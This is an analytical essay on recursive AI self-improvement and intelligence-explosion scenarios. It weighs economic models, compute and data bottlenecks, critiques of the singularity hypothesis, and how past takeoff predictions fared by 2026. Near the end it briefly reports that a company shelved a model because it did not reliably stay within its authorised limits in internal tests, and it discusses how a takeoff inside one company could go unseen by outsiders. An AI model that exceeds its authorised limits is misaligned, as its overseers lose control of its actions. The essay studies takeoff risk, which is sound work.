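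The threshold is no more certain. Ho more recently estimated that efficiency rises tenfold a year when improvements after pretraining are included. If research effort still only triples, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 percent, below the 9 percent estimate. Researchers who looked only at pretraining estimated that efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year, which would raise the threshold to about 18 percent. So "not yet" is a reasonable reading of the data, but it relies on two doubtful inputs whose errors could easily cancel or add up.

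In METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), a note on the paper, two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They consider the link from better models to faster algorithmic progress the most uncertain part of the loop.

The 9 percent is also probably out of date. It is an average over 16 points, but the condition depends on what the next point would add. The step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did almost nothing for AI research, because neither model could do any of it, while the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped a great deal. If the effect of each point has been growing, the latest one adds more than the average. Cunningham and colleagues also cite OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute going to internal coding AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. A company would be unlikely to move so much scarce compute to something it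 found useless, though the increase doesn't show how much the AI helped.

They suggest a second way to estimate the same link, which gives some idea of how far the figure could rise. Older estimates of how developers can trade model quality against the number of copies imply that one more index point is worth about as much as 15 to 30 percent more copies. The effect on total research effort is that percentage multiplied by the share of the research budget spent on running AI researchers, which nobody outside the companies knows. At the top of the range, the share would have to be slightly over half to reach the 15 percent threshold. At the bottom, even the whole budget would fall just short. These are rough figures from two studies of different tasks, and they assume that developers spend their money efficiently. Still, they suggest that the loop could pass the threshold if AI did most of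 the research, though perhaps not by much.

A loop below the threshold still speeds up progress. Suppose research effort depends partly on AI and partly on outside inputs, such as new staff and chips, that grow at a steady rate. By the same growth equation, a loop at half the required strength eventually doubles the rate of progress those inputs would support alone. At nine-tenths of the required strength, it multiplies that rate by ten. The condition for C2 can therefore fail while AI makes progress several times faster, which is enough for some versions of C3. But the extra speed lasts only as long as the outside inputs keep growing.

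Growing inputs can also become part of the loop. Better AI earns more money, which buys more chips and data, which make better AI. When Cunningham and colleagues add these economic loops to the software loop, the total can exceed 1 even if the software loop alone does not. They leave the economic loops out of their calibration, partly because they expect them to be slower. An acceleration that needed these loops could still matter enormously, but it would not be a software intelligence explosion, and it would have to wait for factories and power stations to be built.

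### Faster than exponential, but not infinite

If the example with r = 1.2 continues past the fifth doubling, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into about 46 months, which is absurd. In Jones's equation, every self-sustaining acceleration with a constant r above 1 ends this way. Tadepalli points out that his own model has the same property, so defining an explosion as lasting acceleration is equivalent there to defining it as infinite growth in finite time.

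Ord argues that the two are quite different and that the equation hides this because it allows growth to depend only on a power of A. If growth were proportional to A times its logarithm, progress would be faster than any exponential and would speed up for ever, but A would be finite at every date. This might happen if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as their number rose. Ord admits that this is a narrow case, which a little duplication of work could rule out.

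His second argument is much stronger. Jones's equation lets every gain feed back into research immediately, whereas AI improves in rounds that each take time. Suppose A starts at 1 and each round adds the square of its current value. Over four rounds, A grows to 2, 6, 42 and then 1,806. This is explosive by any ordinary standard, but A stays finite after any finite number of rounds. If the same rule applied continuously, A would reach infinity in the time one round takes.

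If improvement happens in rounds, growth can become infinite in a finite time only if the rounds shorten towards zero quickly enough. If they last one year, half a year, a quarter of a year and so on, infinitely many fit into two years. But if they last one year, a half, a third, a quarter and so on, their total length has no limit, so growth never becomes infinite in a finite time. The size of the gain in each round hardly matters, provided the gains don't shrink too fast.

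Ord thinks it highly unlikely that the generation time could approach zero. An AI can rewrite the instructions and tools around an existing model in seconds, but those changes would probably stop producing gains if the model itself stayed the same. Pretraining a better model takes months, and developing a new way of making chips takes decades. If each doubling in the earlier example is one round, and no round can take less than three months, the sixth doubling would already reach that limit. From then on, growth would be exponential at a fast but constant rate, twice the starting one.

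He considers a path like this quite plausible. Progress would start at its human pace, speed up as AI shortened the rounds, settle into a faster exponential once machines did everything, and finally level off. C2 would be true during the second stage and false afterwards. Whether C3 was true would depend mostly on how short the rounds became, and r gives little information about that.

This also limits what measurements like Cunningham and colleagues' can establish. Their condition concerns the loop's strength at one moment, and Ord shows that a finite stretch of data cannot prove or rule out growth towards infinity without assuming the shape of the whole curve. He would still count a loop strength above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and one below 1 as some evidence against it. But near the threshold, tiny differences in strength lead to very different outcomes, and current estimates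 are far too rough to detect them. He recommends also looking at whether the loop is getting stronger and how much shorter the rounds could become.

Whether progress seems to speed up also depends on how it is measured. Chess programs' ratings have risen in roughly a straight line, but the rating scale is logarithmic, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have risen exponentially. Some measures can even reach infinity without anything very dramatic happening. If an AI stopped making mistakes on a certain kind of task, the average time between its mistakes would become infinite, but its success rate would only rise to 100 percent. Ord thinks METR's time horizon is somewhat like this. If it shot up towards infinity, AI would have become completely reliable at the kinds of tasks METR uses, but might still be slow to learn anything new.

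## What could hold the loop back?

The condition for a self-sustaining acceleration combines all the inputs to AI research into one quantity, research effort. But a laboratory needs researchers, chips for experiments, data, and time to train its models. If AI multiplies only one of these, the others may limit how fast research can go.

### Chips for experiments

A developer can run as many copies of an AI researcher as its chips allow, but testing the copies' ideas also takes chips. If experiments already use all the available chips, a thousand extra researchers may mostly add to the experiments waiting to run.

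Economists call two inputs complements if more of one does little good without more of the other, and substitutes if one can largely replace the other. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one can replace the other. At 0, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, and above 1, they are substitutes. The table shows by what factor a laboratory's research output grows when AI multiplies its researchers but its chips stay fixed, assuming that researchers and experimental compute start out equally important.

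| σ | 10 times the researchers | 1,000 times the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 |

When σ is below 1, there is a limit to how much adding researchers can raise output. At 0.5, they can at most double it. Whitfill and Wu (2025) derive the conditions for an explosion in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* If σ is below 1, an explosion on fixed chips requires ideas to get easier to find as algorithms improve, and in that case a constant number of human researchers could have set one off without any AI. If σ is above 1, the usual condition applies, that r, the return to research, exceeds 1.

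If the elasticity of substitution is exactly 1, r multiplied by the weight of labour in research has to exceed 1 for self-improvement to accelerate. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses this middle case for research in general and takes a weight of 0.7 from American data on research spending, so r would have to be above 1.43. AI companies spend a much larger share on chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training AI models. With that weight, r would have to be above 3, which is higher than any of the central estimates so far.

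A lot depends on σ, which Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate from what AI companies bought. If computing gets cheaper relative to salaries and companies respond by using far more of it per employee, computing and labor look like substitutes. Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek for various years between 2014 and 2024, 27 company-years in all. Their first estimate of σ was 2.58, well within the range for substitutes.

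They then replaced the amount of compute with the number of nearly full-size experiments it could run, because a useful experiment may have to grow as models do. This changed their estimate of σ to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would make researchers and experiments perfect complements. The same 27 observations support opposite conclusions because a unit of computing had become much cheaper relative to wages, while a full-size experiment had become more expensive.

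The data are too poor to choose between the two estimates. Companies rarely publish how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024, that it was one third of training compute at every company in every year. An Epoch AI estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues is very different, with about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute that year going to experiments and only 10 percent to final training runs. Holding the ratio constant is a problem because it implies that the number of full-size experiments a company could run never changed, and the second estimate depends on that number. An error in the ratio's level alone would not affect the results, because the method relies on changes.

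The best reply to the compute objection is that good researchers need fewer and smaller experiments. If results at a thousandth of full size carry over to the largest models, the same chips allow a thousand times as many tests. That would help a lot, but a fixed advantage like this speeds up research only once. For research to keep accelerating, AI would have to keep getting better at learning from small tests.

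Limited compute for experiments is probably the most serious threat to C2, the claim that the loop can sustain its own acceleration, but nobody has shown that it rules C2 out. Cunningham and colleagues suggest an easy way to learn more, which is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### Algorithms that pay off only at scale

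Another weakness of small experiments is that some of the best ideas look unimpressive until somebody tries them on a large model. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) set out to explain an earlier estimate that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed well-known improvements from a small model and measured how much extra compute it then needed. Most made less than a twofold difference. Together, the tested improvements and the switch from the LSTM (an older kind of network) to the transformer (the design behind today's language models) cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, whereas multiplying their separate effects would have predicted 21.7. Even with generous allowances for untested improvements, they could explain less than a hundredfold gain at small scale.

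Training LSTMs and transformers at several sizes suggested where the rest came from. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach one level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. If this trend is extended to the training budgets of 2023, switching to early transformers reduces the compute needed by a factor of 352. Dividing compute better between larger models and more data adds a factor of 3.7, and this also matters more at larger scale. Changes that help equally at any size add a factor of only 2.6. Multiplied together, these factors come to roughly 3,360, and the two changes that depend on size account for 88 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale.

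This is a problem for a loop that has to run on a fixed stock of chips. Much of the apparently steady improvement in algorithms may come from one or two old ideas that helped more as computing budgets grew, and those gains would stop growing if budgets did. Tadepalli's lowest estimate of efficiency growth, 9 percent a year, counts only the factor of 2.6. Estimates also depend on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers with a "mixture of experts" design, which uses only part of the network at a time. The efficiency of these models grows by 63 percent a year when measured against an LSTM, but stays at a constant twofold advantage when measured against an ordinary transformer.

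The factor of 352 is a very long extrapolation, though, since the largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters. The experiments also left out better data and reinforcement learning.

Cunningham and colleagues accept that past progress has favoured large models, but suggest this is because companies with growing budgets had good reason to look for methods that work at scale and little reason to look for ways to get more out of a fixed budget. An AI confined to a fixed number of chips would look for the latter, as some academic groups already do.

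The reply is reasonable, but nobody knows how many such methods there are to find. The same paper illustrates the case where there are none with a deliberately extreme model, in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithmic quality and training compute. If compute is 10, raising quality from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it further, even to 1,000, adds nothing.

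### Data, and skills that are hard to check

Even with better algorithms, a model can't learn much that its training data do not contain. Cunningham and colleagues cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that most of what people call algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Better filtering of pretraining text seems to be a one-time gain. But developers can keep producing practice tasks for reinforcement learning, and AI can help write them, so a shortage of text need not stop the loop.

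But every practice task needs a checker, so the data problem is largely a problem of checking results. A computer can easily check whether a program runs faster. Judging whether a research plan is good or whether a manager handled a dispute well is much harder and may take months.

That is the main reason to expect acceleration only in easily checked skills. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, whether the loop accelerates does not depend on broad skills. For broad skills to accelerate too, gains in algorithmic efficiency have to keep improving them.

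Broad skill can grow more slowly even as algorithms improve faster. Suppose three successive doublings of algorithmic efficiency take 6, 5 and 4.2 months and raise some measure of broad skill by 10, 8 and 6.4 points. That measure then rises by 1.67 points a month during the first doubling, 1.6 during the second and about 1.5 during the third.

The two kinds of skill may not stay separate. The economists themselves point out that a system designed only to raise benchmark scores might discover a way to learn from far fewer examples, or to keep learning while people use it. Either discovery could quickly turn narrow progress into broad progress. There is little evidence for this so far.

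### Growth spurts

The part that AI fails to improve may also lie inside AI research, which is what turns an acceleration into a mere growth spurt. For two necessary processes whose compute costs add up, Cunningham and colleagues use the formula

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

where A is overall efficiency and A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes. Suppose AI can improve only the second, which uses 90 percent of the compute at the start. If A starts at 1, then A₁ is 10 and A₂ is about 1.11.

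| Improvement in A₂ | Overall efficiency, A |
|---|---|
| none | 1.0 |
| 2 times | 1.8 |
| 10 times | 5.3 |
| 100 times | 9.2 |
| unlimited | 10 |

The early gains are nearly as large as the improvement in A₂ and may be enough to make progress accelerate. Later gains are very small because the unimproved process by then uses most of the compute. A low ceiling also limits later gains. If the code that runs a chip already achieves 50 percent of the best possible speed, even a perfect programmer can only double that speed.

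Thorstad uses the same arithmetic to argue against an intelligence explosion. If nine-tenths of an algorithm can speed up and one-tenth can't, the whole can become at most ten times faster. He concludes, correctly, that a single bottleneck is enough to slow growth, but how much this matters depends on when the slowdown comes. At the threefold yearly rate that Cunningham and colleagues assume, a tenfold gain is about two years of progress in algorithms. If AI made that gain in a few months, C2 would fail soon afterwards, but something close to C3, years of progress in months, would already have happened. With two equal processes, as in the earlier example, the whole spurt would be worth less than eight months' progress.

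A METR experiment shows what such a stall might look like. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. Each 1 percent of speedup by human contributors costs roughly $2,500 in labour. The agents found their first speedups much more cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending on a run. The agents' curve comes from a single run, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but its shape fits a common observation that agents quickly find the easy improvements and then get stuck.

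### The steps that still need people

Research also involves choosing a problem, noticing that a result looks wrong, and deciding when to give up on an idea. If AI can write all the code but can't do these things well, the people who can will become the bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues cite mixed evidence on this. In one study, AI-generated research ideas were rated highly compared with people's, while another found AI weak at both research taste and carrying out the work.

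In Tadepalli's model, the remaining human work limits the loop. The model treats AI research as many tasks that complement one another. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work AI does on them per unit of compute. The numbers of chips and human researchers are fixed, so more efficient AI means more AI labour.

The table shows total research output as a multiple of what the human staff would produce alone, calculated with his formula and his central value of 0.61 for σ. Here σ measures how well one research task can substitute for another.

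| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour 9 times human labour | 99 times | 999 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 4.2 | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| 90 percent | 10 | 68 | 206 |
| 99 percent | 10 | 100 | 958 |

When AI can do half the tasks, multiplying its labour more than a hundredfold raises output only from 4.2 to 5.8, because the human half of the work limits the total. Economists call this the Baumol effect, in which activities that have not improved take up a growing share of total cost as others become very cheap. But extending AI to more tasks is not enough either. In the first column, output stays at 10 when the share rises from 90 to 99 percent, because the same chips have to cover more work. In the long run, whichever of capability and efficiency contributes less determines how fast output grows.

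Tadepalli estimates that capability is growing easily fast enough and that efficiency is growing barely fast enough. His capability estimate looks too optimistic. He assumes that AI can do every research task up to a certain length, and that each doubling of this length automates about 60 percent of the remaining human work. Five doublings would leave only about 1 percent of that work. At the recent pace of one doubling every 131 days, five doublings would take less than two years, though part of that pace comes from growth in training compute.

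That may be realistic for tasks with clear goals, like most of METR's, but it is much less plausible for choosing what to work on. The model also weights tasks by the hours they take, so it gives little weight to a research director's decision that takes an afternoon but could waste or save a year.

The model may also be too pessimistic because its human share never reaches zero. AI that chooses research directions better than any person counts only as more efficient. Tadepalli says full automation would need a different model. This one also leaves out experimental compute, so a loop that met both of his conditions could still run short of chips for testing.

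### Waiting for a training run

The length of each round of improvement, which Ord calls the generation time, also limits the loop, because adding researchers does little to shorten a training run that is already under way.

If a full training run takes three months, six months allow two new generations. At a normal rate of threefold a year, three years of algorithmic progress would raise efficiency 27-fold. Fitting that into six months would require a little more than a fivefold gain per generation, which is a lot but not absurd. A takeoff within a few weeks would not leave time for even one full run, so training time is a much bigger problem for S1, the claim that the takeoff lasts hours to weeks, than for C3.

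A developer has some ways around the wait. A method that halves the compute needed can train an equally good model in half the time on the same chips. But because that model is no better, speeding up the rounds partly means improving the model less in each one. Gundlach and colleagues also mention techniques that shorten training by using the hardware better, without reducing the number of calculations. And researchers can keep improving their methods during a run, even though the AI helping them stays the same.

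Further reinforcement learning on an existing model requires no new pretraining, but it is an open question how far the loop could get with only that and better tools.

### Thorstad's case against the singularity

Thorstad combines several of these limits into a general case against the singularity hypothesis, his name for the idea that self-improving AI will soon become orders of magnitude more intelligent than humans. He argues that the hypothesis's defenders have not made their case, but he does not try to prove it impossible.

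Thorstad is most convincing when he examines those defenders. Chalmers supports his proportionality thesis with the example of Alan Turing, who he says was only a little better at design than the average person but produced a computer, while the average person would have produced nothing important. Thorstad answers that one example from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, cannot show that returns will stay high through many rounds of self-improvement. He adds that some of Turing's contemporaries may well have been more intelligent than him but much worse at designing computers.

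Bostrom derives an intelligence explosion by supposing that AI systems had doubled in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort. But the effort was far from constant. By one estimate, keeping up Moore's law (the doubling of transistors on a chip every two years) took 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971.

Thorstad also uses that figure to argue more broadly that good ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first, and points out that a cleverer angler would still be fishing in the same pond.

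The argument is sound, but r already accounts for it, and his example of computer chips even supports the opposing view. Between 1971 and 2014, transistor counts doubled about 21 times, while research effort doubled just over four times. That gives an r of about 5, far above the threshold. AI software may have much lower returns, and chip makers also needed expensive new factories, but the example shows that r can be high even when the required research effort rises steeply.

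His argument from physical limits is mainly about hardware. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, chip factories cost billions of dollars, and dense circuits overheat. A software intelligence explosion assumes a fixed stock of chips, so these limits affect it only through the shortages of compute for experiments and training. They also don't stop companies from buying more chips. Local opposition may be a more immediate obstacle. Cunningham and colleagues report that it led to at least 20 American data-centre projects being cancelled in the first three months of 2026.

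Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources that go into it. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. He notes that if intelligence had kept pace with the number of transistors on a chip, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years.

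This is a good argument against inferring an intelligence explosion directly from a hardware trend, but it has less force against the core version of the hypothesis. The straight lines in chess and Go partly reflect their logarithmic rating scales. The loop also does not need intelligence to be proportional to compute. Cunningham and colleagues' condition already accounts for the modest gains from extra compute, and is met if those gains raise research productivity enough.

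The AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of generalising to the new tasks. Thorstad mentions this definition as one way to make the singularity hypothesis measurable. By this definition, a model that does better only because it trained on more examples has not become more intelligent, so rising benchmark scores could greatly overstate the kind of growth that Good had in mind. This matters for the loop only if AI research requires skills that models can't acquire from the practice available to them. Choosing new research directions may be such a skill, because few examples exist and results take a long time.

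The remaining objection is Thorstad's demand for extraordinary evidence. The hypothesis he attacks requires high returns to continue while intelligence grows by several orders of magnitude, past every limit in this section, and nobody has extraordinary evidence that they would. A burst that fits a few years of progress into months requires high returns to last only through perhaps one tenfold or thirtyfold gain in efficiency. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a reply to the recent criticism from philosophers, makes a similar distinction. It rejects the most extreme takeoffs as highly improbable but considers it credible that self-improvement could quickly change AI capabilities in ways that matter for safety.

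## What has the history of deep learning done to the strong claim?

The strong claim includes predictions about the years before a takeoff as well as the takeoff itself. Yudkowsky and Hanson debated it eighteen years ago, and Yudkowsky and Christiano five years ago, so we can now compare what they wrote with what has happened since, though none of them wrote their predictions to be scored.

### What Yudkowsky and Hanson expected in 2008

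Hanson and Yudkowsky's published debate runs to several hundred pages, and most of its testable predictions are asides, so the score depends partly on which ones a reader picks. The table covers 2008 to 2013, except for Hanson's view of specialised tools, which comes from a later interview.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Closer so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a hand-built database of facts a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
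| Which will come first, AI or computer copies of scanned brains? | AI | Scanned brains, by a small margin | Yudkowsky |
| Will one system learn many kinds of work? | Yes | Intelligence needs many specialised tools | Yudkowsky |
| Does human-level AI need a lot of compute? | No | Compute matters more than new designs | Hanson |
| Will AI projects converge on similar designs and borrow from one another? | Hardly | Yes | Hanson |
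| Does AI need the knowledge that people have accumulated? | Not much, given the right design | Very much | Hanson, for language models |
| Does progress come from a few big insights or many small ones? | Perhaps ten big ones | Thousands of small ones | Unclear |

Hanson's worst prediction was about Cyc, a project in which people type in facts about the world by hand. Its founder, Douglas Lenat, had concluded that AIs learn slowly because they know so little. Hanson found this plausible and expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's facts. Yudkowsky suggested replacing every English word in such a program with a meaningless symbol to see what it could still do. A chess program would play as well as before, but he thought Cyc would prove to know almost nothing about the real world. Today's language models don't need Cyc, but Lenat's explanation for slow learning has held up better than his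 project, because these models owe much of their ability to the enormous amount of human writing in their training data.

Hanson also expected intelligence to depend on many tools, none of them fully general. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* reports his reasoning that most of the value of ordinary tools lies in the specific ones. A language model counts against this view, because a single network can translate, write code and answer legal questions. Yudkowsky has since claimed credit for predicting that simple designs would generalise widely, but it is hard to find a clear statement of this in the debate. He did write that a machine able to do biology research at a human level would need a mind that could learn many other jobs too, and this prediction about breadth deserves some credit.

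Hanson did much better on compute. Yudkowsky guessed in 2008 that an ordinary desktop computer could run a mind about as clever as a human's, and that even one from 1996 might be enough. In 2011 Hanson wrote that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough to "implement old methods more vigorously". A year later, researchers in Toronto used graphics chips to train AlexNet, an image-recognition network of a familiar type, and it easily beat its rivals. For most of the next decade, the compute used in large training runs doubled about every six months.

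Yudkowsky's guess was about the compute needed to run a mind that somebody already knew how to build. Discovering the design could take far more. He has also said that training runs are huge because human researchers have not been able to think of anything better. He may be right, but anyone who believed him in 2008 would have expected the method that worked to fail.

The argument about locality, claim S2, was about whether a project could keep its improvements to itself. Hanson cited Douglas Engelbart as a cautionary example. In 1962, Engelbart proposed that a team should use computers to build better tools for building tools. Six years later, his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Hanson considered this the best attempt at a self-improving tool company he knew of, yet Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team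 broke up. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users. He also listed the conditions that keep competitors close together, including leaked information, shared standards and reliance on one another's products.

Yudkowsky accepted the list but added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes its input. He thought recursivity explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. He also expected AI designs to differ so much that an improvement to one would be useless to the others. He argued that even two AIs of the same design might form such different concepts of an apple that neither could use the other's thoughts.

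Most leading developers now build on the transformer, which researchers at Google published in 2017, and a better transformer can help with speech and images as well as text. Yudkowsky was partly right about learned content, since nobody can easily copy what one language model has learned into another model with a different training history. But developers can get around this by reading each other's papers and training a model on another model's answers.

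The evidence on human knowledge is more mixed. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go at a superhuman level without studying human games, and Yudkowsky cited this as support for his view. Hanson replied that he had always allowed for quick progress by narrow tools. Language models are much broader than AlphaGo Zero and depend heavily on human writing, which supports Hanson's view. A future system that learned mainly by its own practice could still shift the evidence towards Yudkowsky.

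The evidence doesn't clearly favor either Hanson or Yudkowsky on whether progress comes from many small insights or a few big ones. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has described GPT-4 as a collection of many small improvements on GPT-3, which fits Hanson's view. But Gundlach and colleagues found that two changes account for most of the gain in training efficiency. That is closer to Yudkowsky's view, although both changes mainly helped people with a great deal of compute.

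### Yudkowsky and Christiano in 2021

By 2021 the argument was about how much AI would change the world before it could outthink people. Christiano expected large revenues, heavy investment and a fairly smooth rise in coding ability. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Yudkowsky thought takeoff might take between a few hours and a few years, depending on where one started the clock, but not decades. Almost any outcome that people now seriously discuss would fit that range.

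Christiano has the better record so far, because investment arrived early and AI's coding ability improved over several years. The comparison is a little unfair to Yudkowsky, who mostly declined to make confident predictions about the period before takeoff. But he can't claim credit for events he didn't predict just because they are compatible with his view.

Yudkowsky did win their best-known bet, on whether an AI could by 2025 earn a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. Christiano put the chance below 8 percent and Yudkowsky put it above 16 percent. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores.

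Yudkowsky had considered the result at least twice as likely as Christiano had, so anyone who had trusted them equally should then have trusted Yudkowsky about twice as much on such questions. Christiano had badly underestimated how quickly AI would improve at mathematics. The result is much weaker evidence for a sudden local takeoff, because two large companies achieved it in the same month and neither system went on to surpass humans in every field.

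It is a big stretch to call the change foom-like. Some people do, because the best language models could barely reason until late 2024 and won gold within the following year. But Scott Alexander once illustrated a hard takeoff with an AI that was as clever as a cow on 1 January and by 1 February had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, and started building a ring around the sun.

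### How the four parts have fared

S3 (little compute) looks very weak for language models. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity*, from September 2026, lists Colossus 2 as the largest in operation, at about 946 megawatts. That is enough electricity for nearly two million powerful gaming cards, at roughly half a kilowatt each. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year, 77 percent more than in 2025. Not all of it is for AI, but AI is the main reason for the increase.

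A strict test of S3 requires the first AI that can do most AI research, and developers haven't clearly reached that point. But if weaker models already need more chips than a small project could buy, a stronger model of the same kind is unlikely to be developed first on a modest cluster. Better algorithms will probably let small groups copy it later, after a large company has had it for a while.

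S4 (little economic effect and little warning) has done even worse. OpenAI's annualised revenue (the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve) had passed $40 billion by August 2026, the Business Times reported that month. Anthropic's had passed $65 billion by the end of July, according to a Reuters report based on one unnamed source. In September the heads of both companies briefed the United Nations Security Council on the dangers of AI, the Associated Press reported, so the world's governments have at least heard of the problem.

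S4 has failed the test set out earlier, because AI that still falls short of human researchers has visibly changed investment. The effect on jobs is smaller and harder to interpret. In an August 2026 study of American employment, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found no widespread displacement, but employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. World output is nowhere near doubling in four years, so a weaker form of S4, in which the takeoff starts before AI has transformed the whole economy, could still come true.

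On S2, the leading companies have stayed close. When the testing firm Artificial Analysis revised its index of model capability in early September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first with 53 points. Later that month, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 took the lead with 58. Open models, whose parameters anyone can download, were further back. The news site SiliconANGLE reported in September that Xiaomi claimed 46.3 points for its MiMo-V2.6-Pro, against 45 for GLM-5.3 and 44 for Kimi K3, two other Chinese models.

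So the best open model was about twelve points behind the best closed one. That lead is substantial, but it doesn't leave the rest of the world helpless, and none of these developers is a small project. S2 can be fully tested only during a takeoff, when a company might stop selling its best model and use it to pull ahead. The evidence so far makes the small-project part of the claim very hard to believe, but a large company could still break away.

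There has been little chance to test S1 (a takeoff of hours to weeks) directly. Progress since GPT-4 has been fast, but it has taken more than three years. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose, often in small steps, from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Over roughly the same period, METR's 50 percent time horizon rose from about three and a half minutes to at least sixteen hours.

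A smooth curve up to now doesn't rule out a sharp bend later. In 2008, Yudkowsky compared AI self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron leads to 0.9994 more, almost nothing is left of the reaction after ten thousand generations, but at 1.0006 it has grown about four hundredfold. A tiny, continuous change in the process makes an enormous difference to the result, so someone who watched the output only below the threshold of one new neutron per neutron might see nothing unusual.

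The steady scores do count against Yudkowsky's view that researchers could not push AI past the cleverest humans without an intelligence explosion. Models now do some kinds of mathematics and programming better than almost any person, and people still largely direct the work of improving them. Yudkowsky could answer that these skills are too narrow to count. That reply gets harder to defend as models gain more skills, but it will be reasonable as long as AI lacks something essential to research.

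### Sudden gains on single tests

Averages can hide jumps, and scores on some individual tests have risen very fast. ARC-AGI-3 tests models on small interactive puzzles without telling them the rules. People can solve all of the puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported a top model score of 0.5 percent in its spring 2026 paper, *ARC-AGI-3*. Claude Opus 5 scored about 30 percent in July, and the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7 percent in September.

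GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9 percent that day with a different harness, the software that connects a model to the puzzles and manages its memory of what it has tried. That harness used features designed by OpenAI, so 62.7 percent is the right figure to compare with the earlier scores. Still, changing the software around a finished model raised its score by 37 points without a new training run, so the time needed for training doesn't rule out quick improvements of this sort.

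The rise looks less abrupt if we treat the scores as chances of success and convert them to odds. The odds were about 1 to 200 in March, 1 to 2.3 in late July and 1.7 to 1 in early September, so they roughly tripled every month in both periods. That growth is very fast but steady, although three results from different models are too few to establish a trend. A modest gain in ability can also produce a huge gain in score when many puzzles are of similar difficulty, because they can become solvable at about the same time.

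FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, shows a similar pattern over a longer period. The best score was about 5 percent in July 2025. In September 2026, the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6 percent on a corrected set of the problems. Such results are a good reason to doubt any prediction that AI won't be able to do something next year because it can't do it now. If one missing skill is holding back AI research, AI could gain it within months. But none of these jumps came from a small project or left the leading companies without rivals.

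Public tests also miss models that developers keep to themselves, so the best AI may be noticeably better than any that outsiders can measure. In October 2026, The Next Web reported that OpenAI had published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. About a week earlier, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

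This matters most for S1 and S2, because if a takeoff of a few weeks began inside a company, the public scores might not change until it was over. It helps S4 much less, because outsiders know that these hidden models exist, and the companies building them are among the most closely watched in the world.

### Could a different kind of AI still foom?

Most of this evidence concerns language models, not the brain-like algorithm that Byrnes expects. *Foom & Doom 1* cites the human brain as proof that such an algorithm exists. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, has about a hundred million similar units, and the instructions for building the whole brain fit into a fairly small genome. Yet people with the same brain design invented farming, computers and rockets without evolution adding a new part for each. Byrnes calls whatever makes this possible a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and thinks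 that language models don't have it.

Language models improved gradually in public, but he argues that the brain-like AI he has in mind would not. A language model learns a great deal of existing human knowledge by imitating text, so it becomes useful early but may struggle to go much further. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, as DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero did. It might look unimpressive for years, but once it reached human level, the same process would take it further with little extra work. It would need so little compute that its developers would have no reason to sell early versions to pay for chips.

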